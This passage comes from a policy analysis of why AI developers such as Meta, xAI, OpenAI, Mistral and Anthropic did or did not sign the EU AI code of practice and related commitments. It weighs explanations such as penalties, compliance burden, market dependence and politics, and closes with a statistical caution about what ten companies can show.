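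Worry about how the Commission would use code commitments in setting fines could also have led Meta to refuse to sign. If the same fear can lead one company to sign and another to refuse, it doesn't help predict which companies will sign. Penalties do seem to matter for duties that bind everyone, as the rush of training summaries in the summer of 2026 suggests.

Joining is easier when it takes little extra work, but that doesn't determine whether a company joins. Meta had published a framework before the code existed, so the safety chapter should have required about as little extra work from Meta as from Google. Meta could have signed that chapter without the copyright chapter, but it didn't sign. Neither Meta nor xAI has filed a Hiroshima report, which would take even less work. Mistral, by contrast, signed the whole code without a published framework.

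The burden of compliance could explain why xAI did not sign the EU code's transparency and copyright chapters, if its objection to the copyright rules reflects how it collects data. It does not easily explain why xAI signed the safety chapter. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so complying with that chapter should have taken a lot of work. Either xAI does more testing than outsiders can see or it expected to satisfy the chapter mainly through paperwork. In Korea, filing was easy for Anthropic, which could name its new subsidiary as its domestic representative. It would have been nearly as easy for OpenAI, which had already given its Korean subsidiary that role under the privacy law.

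Of the possible reasons for joining, dependence on a market or on goodwill fits the most cases. OpenAI ranked EU countries among its top markets when it signed the EU code, and later wrote that clear, workable rules give companies "the certainty to keep building". Mistral's home market is Europe. Anthropic filed in Korea shortly before it opened an office in Seoul.

Meta is harder to explain. Before July 2025 it kept some of its models out of Europe, so it had little model business there to protect. By 2026 it was releasing models in the EU on launch day, but it still hadn't signed. The Commission's cases against its social networks may have left it little goodwill to lose, but X was in the same position and its sister company xAI signed a chapter. OpenAI is also hard to explain by commercial interest, because it too wants Korean customers but had not filed by August.

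Domestic politics explains the Chinese developers' decisions better than the American developers'. None of the Chinese companies in the first table has signed the code. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the companies they scored from outside Europe and the United States had signed. Cohere of Canada, which they did not score, is a full signatory, so the pattern has at least one exception. The Chinese developers may also have expected signing to bring them little business, regardless of their government's views.

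American companies responded differently to the code despite being under the same government. The US administration had accused the Commission of forcing them to sign, yet five of those in the table signed the whole code, xAI signed one chapter and Meta refused. Politics fits Meta's and xAI's later conduct better, since both accepted commitments at the White House in September 2026. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed both the code and the White House commitments.

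### How little ten companies can prove

Seven of the ten developers had a published framework in December 2025, including five of the six full signatories and two of the other four. This is weak evidence of a link between signing and having a framework. If six of the ten companies were picked at random, at least five of them would have a framework one time in three (70 of the 210 possible picks). If Mistral had published a framework too, all six signatories would have had one, and a random pick would still produce that result about one time in eight.

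The calculation is generous because it treats the ten companies' decisions as independent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic the same result on 85 of 100 indicators. The companies also watched one another in July 2025. All but one of the large signatories announced their decisions within three weeks, and Meta's refusal was already public for part of that time. The number of independent decisions may be closer to two or three than ten.

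Each of the four explanations can be reconciled with any of the three awkward facts by adding one assumption about a single company, such as that Meta has poor relations with Brussels or that xAI does safety work it hasn't disclosed. Companies' own statements don't settle the matter, since a developer that signed to please a regulator would be unlikely to say so. Internal documents from a lawsuit or an investigation might settle it, as might a company changing its mind. None of the ten is known to have reversed its position. Meta has stayed out, xAI has added no chapter, and all six full signatories were still on the list in September 2026.
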